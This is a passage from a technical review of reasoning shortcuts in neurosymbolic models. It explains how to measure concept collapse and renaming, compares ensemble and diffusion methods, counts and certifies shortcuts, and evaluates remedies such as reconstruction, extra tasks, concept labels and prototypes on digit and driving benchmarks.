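The table shows how often the renamed, entangled and collapsed models give each output on the same 100 annotated driving images, 25 for each combination of red light and pedestrian.

| Model | True vector | Output (0, 0) | Output (0, 1) | Output (1, 0) | Output (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Renaming | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
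| Renaming | (1, 0) | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Renaming | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Entangled | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entangled | (0, 1) | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Entangled | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Entangled | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Collapse | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collapse | (0, 1) | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Collapse | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Collapse | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

Raw accuracy is the share of images whose output equals the true vector. Accuracy after matching uses the best names for single concepts or the best translation for whole vectors. The collapse score is

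Cls = 1 − p/m,

where m is the number of available vectors and p is the number that the model outputs at least once. In the table, p is the number of columns with an entry above zero.

| Measure | Renaming | Entangled | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Accuracy after matching single concepts | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Accuracy after matching whole vectors | 100% | 100% | 75% |
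| Collapse score | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The measures are most informative in combination:

| Raw accuracy | After matching single concepts | After matching whole vectors | Collapse score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | The model has learned the intended concepts |
| Lower | 100% | 100% | 0 | Renaming |
| Lower | Lower | 100% | 0 | Entangled remapping |
| Lower | Lower | Lower | Above 0 | Collapse |
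| Lower | Lower | Lower | 0 | Images with the same true vector get different outputs |

SENN's results on sum parity fit the last row.

The table assumes that the annotated images cover every combination. Real models also misclassify some images, so "lower" has to mean lower than ordinary errors can explain. Matching whole vectors also requires several images per vector, because if each vector occurs only once, any model that gives every image a different output matches perfectly, whatever it has learned. It is safer to find the matching on half of the images and calculate accuracy on the other half.

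### How reliable is the collapse score?

The collapse score cannot detect a renaming. In an experiment from *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, DeepProbLog learned the parity of four bits, with a separate network for each bit. It got 99% of the answers but only 51% of the bits right, and its collapse score was 0.01. Separate networks can preserve the parity only if they flip an even number of bits. This allows seven shortcuts, all renamings, six of which flip exactly two bits.

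The paper attributes the 51% to models having no preference between the correct reading and the shortcut. But if some runs had been entirely right and others entirely flipped, each run's accuracy would have been close to 100% or 0%. The standard deviation over five runs was only 6 percentage points, so the models probably flipped two bits in every run.

The score can also miss a collapse, because a single stray prediction makes a value count as used. Suppose an extractor reads 10,000 digit images and outputs 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Its collapse score is 0.8. If it outputs each of the other eight values for just one image, the score falls to 0. Counting only the most frequent values that together make up 99% of the outputs would keep the score at 0.8.

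This may have happened in another of the paper's experiments, where models had to check one equation with sums and one with products. DeepProbLog read 11% of the digits correctly, with an F1 score of 0.03 and a collapse score of 0.01. If all ten digits are equally common, uniform random guessing would give an F1 of about 0.10, and always guessing the same digit would give 0.02. The low F1 suggests the model mostly used one or two values. An ordinary neural network had nearly the same accuracy and F1, but its collapse score was 0.80.

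#### What counts as available?

The score also depends on how one counts the available vectors. The driving benchmark BDD-OIA has 21 binary concepts and therefore 2,097,152 possible vectors, but only 4,572 test images. If m included all possible vectors, even a perfect extractor would score above 0.99. The benchmark's software therefore counts only vectors that occur as true vectors or outputs on the test set.

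This solves one problem but creates another. Suppose the test images never show a pedestrian and a red light together. The table gives the scores of three models that all answer correctly.

| Output for (0, 0) | Output for (0, 1) | Output for (1, 0) | Vectors merged | p | m | Collapse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | None | 3 | 4 | 0.25 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Two | 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
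| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | Two | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |

The first model has a positive score although it keeps every distinction in the test. The other two merge the same vectors but have different scores. A score above 0.5 does prove a collapse, because the model then has fewer outputs than there are true vectors. DeepProbLog's score of 0.86 in the simulated traffic scenes therefore proves a collapse, while the ordinary network's 0.43 does not.

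Scores for single values and whole vectors can differ as well. In the Kandinsky benchmark, each figure has one of three shapes and one of three colors. An extractor that outputs only red squares, blue circles and yellow triangles uses three of the nine combinations, which gives a score of 0.67. Scoring shapes and colors separately gives 0 for both.

Despite these flaws, the score can help show whether a model has merged concepts, which F1 alone does not. On MNIST-EvenOdd, where only one of the 35 shortcuts is one-to-one, DeepProbLog had a concept F1 of 0.06 and a collapse score of 0.61. It used about four of the ten digits on average, so it must have merged some of them. Knowing that the images include all ten digits and counting how many values the model outputs is enough to detect this, without annotating each image.

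### Comparing several models

In their overview, Marconato and colleagues suggest another test that works without annotations, which is to train several models until their answers are accurate and then compare their concepts. If the task has no shortcuts, all models with a perfect training score must agree on the concepts in the training data. Disagreement between such models therefore proves that shortcuts exist, but agreement does not prove that there are none. In the two-bit experiment where 11 of 20 networks swapped 0 and 1, five models trained the same way would all agree about 7% of the time.

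Models can also agree because training favors the same shortcut each time. The method bears, which Marconato and colleagues developed for this problem, trains the members of an ensemble one after another and rewards each new member for differing from the others. Member t maximizes

L + γ₁ KL(pₜ ‖ p̄ₜ) + γ₂ H(pₜ).

Here L is the log-likelihood of the right answers, pₜ is the member's distribution over concept vectors, and p̄ₜ is the average distribution of all members so far, including the new one. KL measures how much two distributions differ, and the entropy H measures how uncertain a distribution is. γ₁ and γ₂ weight these two terms. The final model averages its members' distributions, so it is uncertain wherever they disagree.

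The table shows the calibration error for concepts, averaged over five runs. Lower is better. The ordinary ensembles also encourage their members to differ, but without using the rules.

| Task and method | Single model | Ordinary ensemble | bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half, DeepProbLog | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| MNIST-Half, Semantic Loss | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| MNIST-Half, Logic Tensor Networks | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
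| BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The ordinary ensembles barely improved on single models, which suggests that their members often learned similar concepts. Comparing a few separately trained models could therefore miss a shortcut. With bears, five to ten members were enough for a large improvement, although the theory may require one for every correct map. Training time grows in proportion to the number of members. The calibration error for DeepProbLog's answers on MNIST-Half also rose from 0.02 to 0.09.

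On MNIST-Half, bears was uncertain about every digit except 0, and Marconato and colleagues consider this pattern correct. But if a single network reads both digits, the training sums also determine how it must read 1, so the uncertainty about 1 would be a false alarm.

### Why independent predictions hide uncertainty

In the driving task, a model that predicts each concept independently could express only part of its uncertainty. Two-bit parity is an even stricter case. If a and b are the probabilities that the first and second bits are 1, the probability of "odd" is

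a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b.

The probability of "odd" equals 1 only if one bit is certainly 1 and the other certainly 0. If a and b are both 1/2, it is only 1/2. Training therefore pushes the model towards either (0, 1) or (1, 0).

An independent model that assigns probability to several values for each of several concepts also assigns probability to every combination of those values. It can be uncertain without losing accuracy only if every combination gives the right answer. This holds for the five even digits when the task is sum parity, but not for swapping pedestrians and red lights, because the combinations would include (0, 0), which gives the wrong answer. The model can therefore be uncertain between values that can be merged without affecting accuracy, but not between names that must change together.

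An ensemble of independent models can express both kinds of uncertainty. One member can output (0, 1) and another (1, 0), and their average gives each vector a probability of 1/2. The average has to be over whole vectors, because averaging each concept's probability separately and then multiplying would give (0, 0) a probability of 1/4.

A single model can also represent such alternatives if it predicts the concepts jointly. In 2025, van Krieken and colleagues introduced NeSyDM, a neurosymbolic diffusion model that starts with hidden concept values and reveals them over several steps, so later values can depend on earlier ones.

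*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* compares NeSyDM and bears with its own method, orbit averaging, which averages a network's probabilities over all symmetries of the rules. The test uses the task whose rules distinguish only the groups {0}, {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}. The table shows the calibration error for the digits 1 to 5, whose names are uncertain. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

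| Method | Networks | Epochs in total | Calibration error | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1 | 4 | 0.588 | 99.6% |
| bears | 5 | 20 | 0.102 | 99.7% |
| NeSyDM | 1 | 4 | 0.049 | 99.3% |
| NeSyDM | 1 | 40 | 0.021 | 99.7% |
| Orbit averaging | 1 | 4 | 0.013 | 99.6% |

All methods remained well calibrated on the digit 0, so they did not become uncertain about everything. But the comparison favors orbit averaging, which is given the symmetries in advance, while bears and NeSyDM have to become uncertain through training. The task also has only one concept, so it does not test NeSyDM's main advantage, which is predicting several concepts jointly. On a second task, based on parity, NeSyDM failed in two of 20 runs.

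### Can disagreement distinguish renaming from collapse?

An ensemble's average output often does not show whether its members rename or collapse concepts. Suppose one ensemble contains a correct driving model and one that swaps "red light" and "pedestrian". A second ensemble contains a model that labels every reason to stop "red light" and one that labels every reason to stop "pedestrian". Both ensembles can have the same average output. Marconato and colleagues use a mixture like the second as an example of a model that is aware of its shortcuts.

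| Ensemble | Only a pedestrian | Only a red light | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and swapped | Half (0, 1), half (1, 0) | Half (0, 1), half (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Two collapsed models | Half (0, 1), half (1, 0) | Half (0, 1), half (1, 0) | Half (0, 1), half (1, 0) |

The ensembles' averages are identical except on images that show both a pedestrian and a red light, although both members of the first ensemble keep the distinction and both members of the second have lost it.

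One can learn more by running two members on the same unlabeled images and counting how often each pair of outputs occurs. If both models are one-to-one, each output of the first always occurs with the same output of the second. If the first has merged all even digits and the second distinguishes them, a single output of the first occurs with five outputs of the second. This is good evidence of a collapse, but not proof, because the second model might give different outputs to images of the same digit. The comparison also misses a collapse if both models have merged the same digits, even under different names, but counting unused values can still reveal it.

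Orbit averaging removes this evidence. If a network distinguishes 3, 4 and 5, averaging over the symmetries gives each digit a probability of one third for every image of these digits. A network that reads all of them as 3 produces the same result after averaging. The uncertainty comes from the rules and does not show what the network has learned, so an engineer should keep the original outputs as well.

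### Counting shortcuts before training

The tool countrss, part of the rsbench software that accompanies *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, counts the correct maps of a task without training a model. It represents a map as a table of zeros and ones, where a 1 links a true concept value to an output value. A logical formula requires that each true value has exactly one output and that the rules give the right answer for every training combination. Each solution of the formula is a correct map, so a model counter, a standard program for counting solutions, can count the maps.

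The paper reports counts for the logical "and" of three bits and for their parity. The totals match a calculation based on the possible maps for each bit. The three bits can be reordered in 3! = 6 ways, and each bit has four possible functions from true values to output values, two of which are constant, so there are 6 × 4³ = 384 candidate maps. The same calculation separates the one-to-one maps from the collapses.

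| Rules | Training data | Correct maps | One-to-one, including the identity | Collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| And | All combinations | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| And | One example with the answer 1 | 48 | 6 | 42 |
| And | One example with the answer 0 | 336 | 42 | 294 |
| Parity | All combinations | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Parity | One example | 192 | 24 | 168 |

The paper calls all the correct maps shortcuts, even though its totals include the identity map. An engineer could count the one-to-one maps separately by requiring that no two true values share an output, then subtract that count from the total to get the number of collapses.

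These counts assume that the network handles each concept separately. For three-bit parity with complete data, countrss finds no solutions with collapse, while an unrestricted network has 64,960. In the overview, Marconato and colleagues explain that without this assumption the formula would be far too large for current solvers. Even with the assumption, realistic tasks require an approximate counter, which gives a result within a chosen margin of error with a chosen probability. The tool works for all rsbench tasks except BDD-OIA.

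### Certifying that no shortcut exists

Proving that a task has no shortcuts is enough to show that it is safe, and doesn't require counting them. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* presents a procedure for this using answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver searches for all solutions that satisfy a set of rules. The procedure first checks that the intended map satisfies the task's constraints, then excludes this map and searches for another. If the solver proves that no other map satisfies them, the procedure certifies the task as free of shortcuts.

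By default, the procedure searches only for one-to-one maps, so its certificate does not rule out collapse. The paper argues that this restriction loses no generality, because if a valid map is unique, no other map is valid. That is true only if the search for other maps includes maps that merge values. The paper's results contain two counterexamples, MNIST-Half and MNIST-Math.

The number of collapses is the number of maps found without the one-to-one restriction minus the number found with it, as long as neither search reaches the paper's limit of 10,000 maps. If only the unrestricted search reaches the limit, the difference is a lower bound.

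| Task | All shortcuts | One-to-one shortcuts | Collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| MNIST-Half | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 35 | 1 | 34 |
| CLE4EVR | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | at least 4,241 |
| Kandinsky | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | at least 6,545 |
| BDD-OIA | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | unknown |
| SDD-OIA | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | unknown |

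Each search took between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds, but the last four tasks were simplified versions with only two to eight artificial training examples. The Kandinsky version also had 8 concepts instead of 18. Additional examples can rule out maps but never add new ones. A certificate based on a few examples therefore remains valid for a larger training set that includes them, but a count of 10,000 shortcuts may be far too high for the full data.

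## Which remedies prevent collapse, and which restore the right names?

Input reconstruction, contrastive learning and entropy penalties discourage collapse, but they cannot detect renaming. Concept labels, extra rules, further tasks and prototypes can remove both collapse and renaming, because they add information that the original answers lack. In experiments, the first three remedies have rarely worked without any of the other four.

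| Remedy | Can prevent collapse | Can fix the names | Proven to rule out shortcuts | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Yes | No | Yes, if concepts and style stay separate | A second network |
| Contrastive learning | Yes | No | No | Altered copies of the inputs |
| Entropy penalty | Partly | No | No | Almost nothing |
| Extra rules | Sometimes | Sometimes | Depends on the rule | An expert |
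| Further tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the tasks complement each other | More answers |
| Concept labels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Annotated inputs |
| Prototypes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if concepts form separate clusters | A few annotated inputs |

Processing each object separately, as described earlier, mainly prevents entangled remappings. Most of the experiments below already use this remedy.

### Penalties against collapse

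A reconstruction penalty requires a second network, the decoder, which rebuilds the input image from the concept outputs. The penalty grows with the difference between the rebuilt image and the original. If a model labels both 2 and 4 as 4, the decoder has to rebuild two different digits from the same output.

Images of the same digit also differ in handwriting, so the decoder receives additional style variables. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that a map with definite outputs minimizes the penalty exactly when it merges no two vectors:

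α(g) ≠ α(g′) for all different g and g′ in the support.

The proof assumes that the style variables contain no information about the concepts. If a network stored the digit's identity in the style variables, the decoder could rebuild the image even if the concepts had collapsed.

In the three-bit parity task, the reconstruction penalty leaves only 4! · 4! = 576 of the 4⁴ · 4⁴ = 65,536 correct maps counted earlier for an unrestricted extractor. These are the one-to-one maps, so the penalty removes every collapse but keeps every renaming and entangled remapping. When Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on this task with the penalty, the decoder could rebuild the input from the learned concepts, but the concepts were still wrong.

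Contrastive learning compares images instead of rebuilding them. A program makes a slightly altered copy of each image in a training batch, for example by shifting it. Training then pushes the image and its copy towards the same concept output, and pushes different images towards different outputs. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues say this is much easier to train than a decoder but has no formal guarantee. The alterations must also preserve the concept, which rules out turning a 6 upside down because it becomes a 9. A batch usually contains several images of the same digit, and training may push these apart too.

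An entropy penalty encourages the model to use all its concept values equally often. For k concepts, it is

1 − (1/k) Σᵢ Hᵢ,

where Hᵢ is the entropy of the i-th concept's average output, scaled so that equal use of all values gives 1. The penalty is cheap to compute but easy to satisfy without learning the concepts. On sum parity, a network can spread its probability evenly over all five values of the right parity, as described earlier. If even and odd digits are equally common, the penalty is then zero, yet the network cannot tell 4 from 8. The penalty can also work against correct concepts. If only one road image in twenty shows a pedestrian, a correct extractor does not use both values equally often.

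None of these penalties can restore the right names. If a network swaps the outputs for 4 and 9 throughout, its outputs are just as varied and as different from each other as before, and the decoder can learn the swapped names.

Smoothing prevents the extractor from becoming too certain of any concept vector. This rules out shortcuts with definite outputs, but a model can still split its probability equally between two vectors that give the right answer, whichever is true. The overview also warns against combining smoothing with reconstruction or concept labels, since both reward definite outputs.

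### Training on several tasks

If a model learns two tasks with the same concepts, its remapping must preserve the answers to both:

β₁(α(g)) = β₁(g) and β₂(α(g)) = β₂(g) for every g in the support.

Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that training on two tasks together is equivalent to training on a single task that combines both sets of rules. Adding a second task can therefore never add shortcuts, but it may not remove any. With complete data and an unrestricted extractor, it removes shortcuts only if it has different answers for two concept vectors that have the same answer in the first task.

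This is easy to check in the driving task, where the original question is whether the car must stop. The table adds different questions to that one. Each pair again gives the values for red light and pedestrian, and the counts follow from the definitions.

| Additional question | Vectors that still share all answers | Correct maps | One-to-one, including the identity | Collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
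| None | (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | 27 | 6 | 21 |
| Is the road clear and the light not red? | (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | 27 | 6 | 21 |
| How many of the two are present? | (0, 1), (1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| May an ambulance proceed in an emergency? | (0, 1), (1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Both of the last two questions | None | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second row adds nothing, because its answer is the opposite of "stop". The counting question forces the model to distinguish one reason to stop from two, but still lets it swap the concepts. The ambulance question rules out that swap. All four remaining maps identify pedestrians correctly, and they can misread the traffic light only when a pedestrian is present. Labelling "pedestrian" in every image would leave the same four maps, so the answers to the ambulance question constrain the maps as much as those labels would.

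#### Addition, comparison and multiplication

A second task can also help when the training data are incomplete. The overview returns to its example with only two training pairs, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and adds the task of deciding whether the first digit is greater than the second. The answer is "no" for the first pair and "yes" for the second.

This excludes the earlier shortcut, which read 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and would now give "no" for the second pair. But another shortcut remains. It reads 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. This still gives the right sums, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 4 + 1 = 5, and the right comparisons, since 3 is less than 6 and 4 is greater than 1.

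Multiplication is more informative. The readings of 4 and 5 must now have the sum 9 and the product 20, and only the numbers 4 and 5 have both. Likewise, the readings of 3 and 2 must be 3 and 2 in some order. Both shortcuts above fail because 3 × 6 is 18, not 20.

A model can still swap 4 and 5, and it can also swap 2 and 3, because neither a sum nor a product depends on the order of the digits. The overview's conclusion that only the identity remains is therefore not quite right. The comparison question excludes these swaps, so a model that has only these two pairs needs all three tasks.

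| Training answers for the two pairs | Correct maps | One-to-one, including the identity | Collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| Sum and comparison | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Sum and product | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum, product and comparison | 1 | 1 | 0 |

More data can achieve the same result as more tasks. In another example from the overview, the pairs 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 are added to the original addition task. The first pair fixes 5 and therefore 4, and the second fixes 3 and therefore 2. Two extra examples are enough here, but choosing them requires knowing which digits the images show.

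Marconato and colleagues tested this combination in their experiment with three digit pairs, where sums alone and products alone each led to misread digits. The table gives concept F1 scores out of 100, averaged over ten runs.

| Training answers | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Products | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Both | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

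The products rule out the shortcut that the sums allow, and the sums supply the missing information about the digit 2. This combination gives the best result of any remedy in the paper, though the task is small and the second operation was chosen for its effect. For most real tasks, nobody knows in advance which second task would work, and the overview lists designing such tasks as an open problem.

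#### Changing the rules instead

An expert can sometimes break a symmetry by adding a rule to the existing task. In the overview's example, a driving model also has the concept "green light" and a rule that red and green never appear together. If the model swaps pedestrians and red lights, an image of a pedestrian at a green light produces both "red light" and "green light", which breaks the rule. This works only if the training data contains such images.

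The extra rule does not prevent every collapse. An unrestricted extractor can still output only "red light" for every stop. Some tasks also do not allow extra rules. For example, making the rule for addition stricter would change what addition means.

### Concept labels

Labels act on the names directly. If the training data include the true concept vector g for some inputs, the model must satisfy α(g) = g for those vectors. Marconato and colleagues calculated how many maps remain. Suppose an answer belongs to M concept vectors and ν of them have labels. An unrestricted extractor then has M^(M − ν) correct maps for this answer, or (M − ν)! if reconstruction also works perfectly. For three-bit parity, with the labels divided equally between the two answers, this gives:

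| Labelled vectors, out of 8 | Maps with labels alone | Maps with labels and reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,536 | 576 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 36 |
| 4 | 256 | 4 |
| 6 | 16 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

If labels are used alone, they have to cover all eight vectors. With reconstruction, six are enough, because the last vector for each answer follows by elimination. Either way, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of concept combinations, which doubles with every additional bit.

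Separate networks reduce the number of labelled examples needed far more than reconstruction does. If each bit has its own image and its own network, the parity task permits only four maps: the identity and the three that flip two of the bits. A single labelled example then shows which bits the model has flipped.

Engineers can also save effort by labeling only the concepts whose confusion would be dangerous, or by asking for labels where the model is uncertain. According to the overview, asking where the model is uncertain works better with bears, an ensemble method, than with DeepProbLog's own uncertainty, which is often uninformative. Large pretrained models can supply labels with little effort, but they sometimes misidentify even basic concepts.

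### Why the remedies often fail in practice

MNIST-EvenOdd is a good test of these remedies because its 36 correct maps are known. Only the identity and the map that shifts every digit by five are one-to-one. If a penalty prevented collapse, one labelled digit would be enough to decide between these two. Even without a penalty, labels for one even and one odd digit rule out every map except the identity.

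Marconato and colleagues tried reconstruction, the entropy penalty and concept labels on this task, separately and together. The labels covered the digits 4 and 9, so in theory they were sufficient on their own. The table gives concept F1 scores out of 100, averaged over ten runs.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
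| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 0.2 | 0.1 | 38.1 |
| Reconstruction and labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No remedy was enough by itself. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks learned good concepts only with both labels, which supplied the names, and the entropy penalty, which discouraged collapse.

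The failure of labels alone does not contradict the theory, which covers only models with the best possible score on both the answers and the labels. DeepProbLog with labels fell short of this, with an F1 score of 84.9 for the answers. The Semantic Loss reached 99.3, but it predicts answers with a separate neural layer, which can be right even if the concepts are wrong. Marconato and colleagues also tuned the training settings for accurate answers, which does not favor settings that give the labels much influence.

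These scores do not show whether reconstruction prevented collapse, because a model that shifted the digits by five without collapsing them would also score zero. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) ran the same comparison in *Right for the Right Reasons* and also measured collapse. With reconstruction alone, the collapse score was 0.70 for all three methods, so the networks used only three of the ten digits. Reconstruction therefore did not prevent collapse, even on simple images. The two most collapsed of the 36 correct maps also use exactly three digits, and both misread every digit. The entropy penalty prevented collapse only with Logic Tensor Networks, where the collapse score fell to 0.08.

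On the real driving scenes of BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues found a trade-off between concepts and answers:

| DeepProbLog trained with | Answer F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Concept labels and entropy penalty | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Labels improved the concepts much more than the entropy penalty did, but they made the answers slightly worse. They also did not prevent collapse for left turns. In many of those images, the annotators had marked the relevant concepts as absent, and the model learned to mark them absent too.

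#### Models that learn their rules

Bortolotti and colleagues tested the remedies on their concept bottleneck model, using sum parity and the object scenes of Clevr. They added each penalty separately and then all three together, and varied the share of concept labels from 0% to 100%.

More labels reduced collapse and improved both the concepts and the rules. Contrastive learning also reduced collapse, both alone and with the other penalties. But no penalty or combination of penalties improved the concepts or the rules. In the study's preprint, Bortolotti and colleagues report the same pattern on sum parity for DPL*, the version of DeepProbLog that learns its rules.

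Bortolotti and colleagues matched the learned concepts to the true ones before scoring them, so wrong names cannot explain this result. If contrastive learning had given each digit its own output, the matching would have raised the concept score to nearly 1. The networks must have used more values without linking them consistently to digits. This could happen if training pushes apart two images of the same digit, as described above. A lower collapse score therefore does not by itself show that a remedy has preserved the distinctions between concepts.

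### Prototypes

A prototype is a reference point for a concept, calculated from a few labelled examples. The method by Andolfi and Giunchiglia works as follows:

1. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that each image corresponds to a point in space.
2. The prototype of the digit 4 is the average of the embeddings of the images labelled 4.
3. For a new image, the probability of each digit depends on how close the image's embedding z is to the prototype m_c of that digit:

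   p(c) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / Σ_d exp(−‖z − m_d‖²).

4. The rules derive an answer from these probabilities, and training adjusts the network until the answers are right. If there are several labelled images per digit, the network also learns to classify some of them by their distance to the prototypes.

For example, if the squared distance to the prototype of 4 is 1, the squared distance to the prototype of 9 is 3, and all other prototypes are far away, the probability of 4 is 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88.

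Labelled images influence training more in a network with prototypes than in an ordinary one. In an ordinary network, an image without a concept label changes the weights only through the error in the answer, so a handful of labelled images has little effect among thousands of others. With prototypes, every update also depends on the distances to the labelled examples.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one labelled example per concept value can leave as few shortcuts as labelling every image. The proof assumes that the embeddings form separate clusters, with a different nearest prototype for each concept value. This assumption already excludes collapse, so the theorem shows only that the labels then determine the right names. Experiments are needed to test whether prototypes also prevent collapse.

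The table shows DeepProbLog's results on MNIST-EvenOdd, Kand-Logic (a version of the Kandinsky benchmark) and BDD-OIA. F1 scores range from 0 to 1. The pretrained networks first learned from the same labelled images and, except on BDD-OIA, from more than 150 altered copies.

| Benchmark | Labelled images | Measure | No labels | Pretrained on the labels | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | Concept F1 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
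| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | Collapse | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Kand-Logic | 9 | Concept F1 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Kand-Logic | 9 | Collapse | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BDD-OIA | 126 | Concept F1 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| BDD-OIA | 126 | Collapse | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

With one labelled image per concept, concept F1 rose from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the prototypes themselves made a large difference. On Kand-Logic, most of the improvement came from having labels. Pretraining on the same labels did almost as well as the prototypes, because all objects of one shape and color look very similar.

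On MNIST-EvenOdd, combining reconstruction, entropy and labels for every image of a 4 or a 9 gave a concept F1 of 0.98 with DeepProbLog but only 0.35 with the Semantic Loss. Prototypes reached 0.98 with the Semantic Loss, with far fewer labels.

The method depends on a labelled example of every concept. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's concept F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled image, and to 0.42 when two had none. The method places the prototype of a concept without a labelled image at random near the average of the known prototypes.

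In the driving scenes, prototypes more than halved the collapse score but left most concepts wrong. Concept F1 was 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between runs. Whole street scenes with pedestrians do not form a neat cluster the way images of the digit 4 do.

### Preventing collapse first and relabelling afterwards

The overview recommends a two-step procedure for models that tend to collapse. The model is first trained with an entropy penalty, contrastive learning or reconstruction to keep its concepts distinct. A few annotated examples are then used to match the learned concepts to their true names. If the first step prevents all collapse and the model has only renamed its concepts, the second step corrects every remaining error.

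Bortolotti and colleagues followed these two steps by combining all three penalties with matching after training. This did not produce good concepts, but the result covers only models that learn their rules. The procedure can fail for several reasons.

- **Entangled remappings:** Preventing collapse does not prevent a model from mixing its concepts. On three-bit parity, 552 of the 576 maps that survive reconstruction are entangled, and renaming single bits cannot repair them. The best protection is a network that processes each object or concept separately, but in a street scene this requires software that first finds the objects, which can itself make mistakes.
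- **Concepts that look alike:** Reconstruction separates concepts only if they change the image visibly. If two concept values differ in a few pixels, merging them barely increases the penalty. Contrastive learning and prototypes have a similar problem when the embeddings of two concepts overlap.
- **Complex scenes:** To rebuild a street scene, the decoder must reproduce buildings, weather and lighting as well as pedestrians. The overview considers this impractical for BDD-OIA without additional information, such as the outlines of the objects.
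- **Missing combinations:** A model can satisfy the reconstruction condition on its training data and still merge a new combination with a familiar one.

The procedure may also save fewer annotations than expected. In sum parity with a shared extractor, eight labelled digits are enough to name all ten if the extractor is one-to-one, because the last even digit and the last odd digit follow by elimination. Direct supervision needs ten in theory, one for each digit, so the first step saves two labels but makes training more complicated. For entangled three-bit parity, relabelling the model after training takes six labelled vectors, as many as training with labels and reconstruction together.

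The savings are larger when a model has many concepts and has renamed each one separately. In the earlier example with 20 binary concepts, six well-chosen images were enough to identify them all. Andolfi and Giunchiglia, by contrast, annotated 126 images for the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA and still got poor results. But a driving model that learns from answers alone is not guaranteed to rename each concept separately.

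For simple objects such as digits, prototypes currently look like the better use of a small annotation budget, because they use the labels during training, when labels can still prevent collapse. Relabelling makes more sense for an existing model that would be expensive to retrain, provided that its concepts have not collapsed.
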